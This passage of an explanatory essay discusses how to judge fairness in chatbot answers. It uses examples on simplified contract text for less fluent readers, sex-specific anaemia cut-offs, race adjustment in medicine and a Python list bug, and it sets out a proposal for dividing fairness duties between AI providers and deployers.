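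The hardest part is deciding which traits can justify a difference. A paid subscription looks like a legitimate reason for better service, but it can exclude poorer people. Truong and colleagues also examined three established measures of stereotyping and found that all three leave d, the set of legitimate traits, empty, so every difference between groups counts as unfair. One of them compares the sentiment of texts about different occupations, where a gloomier text might reflect worse working conditions.

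For Mei's question, b could be how many of five important facts about the contract a reader understands. The averages below are invented. Fluent readers get the standard answer in every row.

| Answer given to less fluent readers | Fluent readers | Less fluent readers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Simpler | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Simplest | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Giving everyone the same text leaves a gap of 1.5 facts. The simpler answer nearly eliminates this gap, but the simplest answer more than doubles it.

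This calculation treats fluency as morally arbitrary. If we treat it as morally decisive instead, we compare only people who are equally fluent, and none of the gaps in the table count as unfair. Even the simplest answer would count as fair, as long as equally fluent people from different countries understood it equally well.

Truong and colleagues write that proficiency may reasonably affect access to language-specific services but "should not create barriers to essential functions". Knowing how much rent you could owe is surely essential, so fluency belongs in s here. It might belong in d if the user wanted help with an English sonnet. Researchers using the framework have to state this choice and justify it themselves, just as they would have to justify the target shares that Zheng and colleagues discuss for invented characters.

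The choice of b also leaves out how an answer makes the reader feel. Mei might understand all five facts and still feel patronised. To detect that, a researcher would have to ask readers to rate how respectful the answer was and compare those scores too.

### A blood test and a programming bug

Suppose a user asks whether a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre is too low. The usual cut-off for anaemia is 130 for men and 120 for women who aren't pregnant, so the result is low for a man and normal for a woman.

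A rule that the answer should never change with identity fails here if the chatbot gives everyone a single verdict, but it works if the answer includes both cut-offs. Giving both is also the safest response when the chatbot doesn't know the user's sex. Wang and colleagues describe a similar solution for translation. The Turkish "o bir doktor" doesn't specify gender, so the software offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". But listing every case gets unwieldy when many traits matter, and someone who has already stated her sex shouldn't have to pick out the answer that applies to her.

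Letting answers depend on identity where it is relevant gives the right result when the user has stated their sex, but it can go badly wrong when the model guesses, as the speech models' health answers to men suggest. Under fair equality of chances, b could be whether the user gets the right verdict, and telling everyone that 125 is normal would give men the wrong one. A test using pairs of prompts that differ only in the stated sex would count the correct answers as a disparity, so an auditor has to mark such questions in advance.

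It is harder to judge when medical answers should differ by ancestry than by sex. Wang and colleagues cite work by Zink and colleagues in which medical models that did not use race could be worse at correcting racial disparities. Other researchers have found that race-adjusted measures can contribute to underdiagnosis. Both findings can be true because race is only a rough stand-in for ancestry and also reflects differences in medical care and records. Adjusting for race therefore requires evidence for the particular condition, and asking about family history may be better than relying on a racial label.

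Suppose a user asks why a Python loop that deletes items from a list skips some of them. This happens because the remaining items move up after each deletion, and looping over a copy of the list fixes this. Sex and ancestry have no bearing on the problem, so all the positions require a correct fix for everyone. They differ over harmless variation, such as a man and a woman getting different but equally good code. A strict rule of identical answers would count that as unfair, while fair equality of chances would not.

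Ambilduke and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Entezami and Endres, which found that personal attributes unrelated to the task can influence AI-assisted software development. Programming experience, however, is relevant to the task. Truong and colleagues think that a coding assistant might reasonably work better for people with basic programming knowledge, and a beginner may need an explanation of what copying a list does. But the model should judge experience from the question and the code, not from the user's name.

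Judging answers by how well they serve each user gives the most sensible results in all these cases, but it is the hardest to measure. Checking for identical answers is much easier and works well as a first test when the trait is clearly irrelevant, as in the Python example.

### Who should make these decisions?

What people use a model for determines what counts as a benefit and which traits may fairly affect it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work on fairness between providers and deployers. Providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, make general models available to others. Deployers build those models into products, as the payments company Klarna did with its customer assistant.

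Raman and colleagues don't want the law to hold providers to one fairness score, because providers can't foresee every use of their models. They want providers to disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields, and to fund research on how training choices affect fairness later. They also doubt that a provider can simply remove bias from a model. A model that could no longer produce racist language might be useless for finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races.

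Deployers are closer to users, so they would report which social groups use the product, what people use it for and how it personalizes answers. They would also evaluate fairness in that setting before and after release, with real and artificial data, and with testers from inside and outside the company. These three choices combine into eight types of evaluation, including benchmarks before release and incident reports afterwards.

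A tenants' advice service could do this for Mei's question by asking users which languages they read comfortably, randomly giving some of them the simpler answer, and checking what they understood. OpenAI couldn't realistically run that experiment for every product that uses its models.

This division of work has drawbacks. A small advice service may not be able to afford such tests, and a model's tendency to simplify probably comes from training that only the provider controls. A company with both roles, as OpenAI has with ChatGPT, would have both sets of duties. Collecting data on which groups users belong to can also put people at risk, including non-citizens, so Raman and colleagues recommend storing it separately and restricting access.

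They also concede that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability. Their proposal specifies what companies should measure and report, but it doesn't set a maximum gap between groups. A deployer could meet all these obligations, find that second-language speakers understand far less of its advice, and leave the product unchanged.
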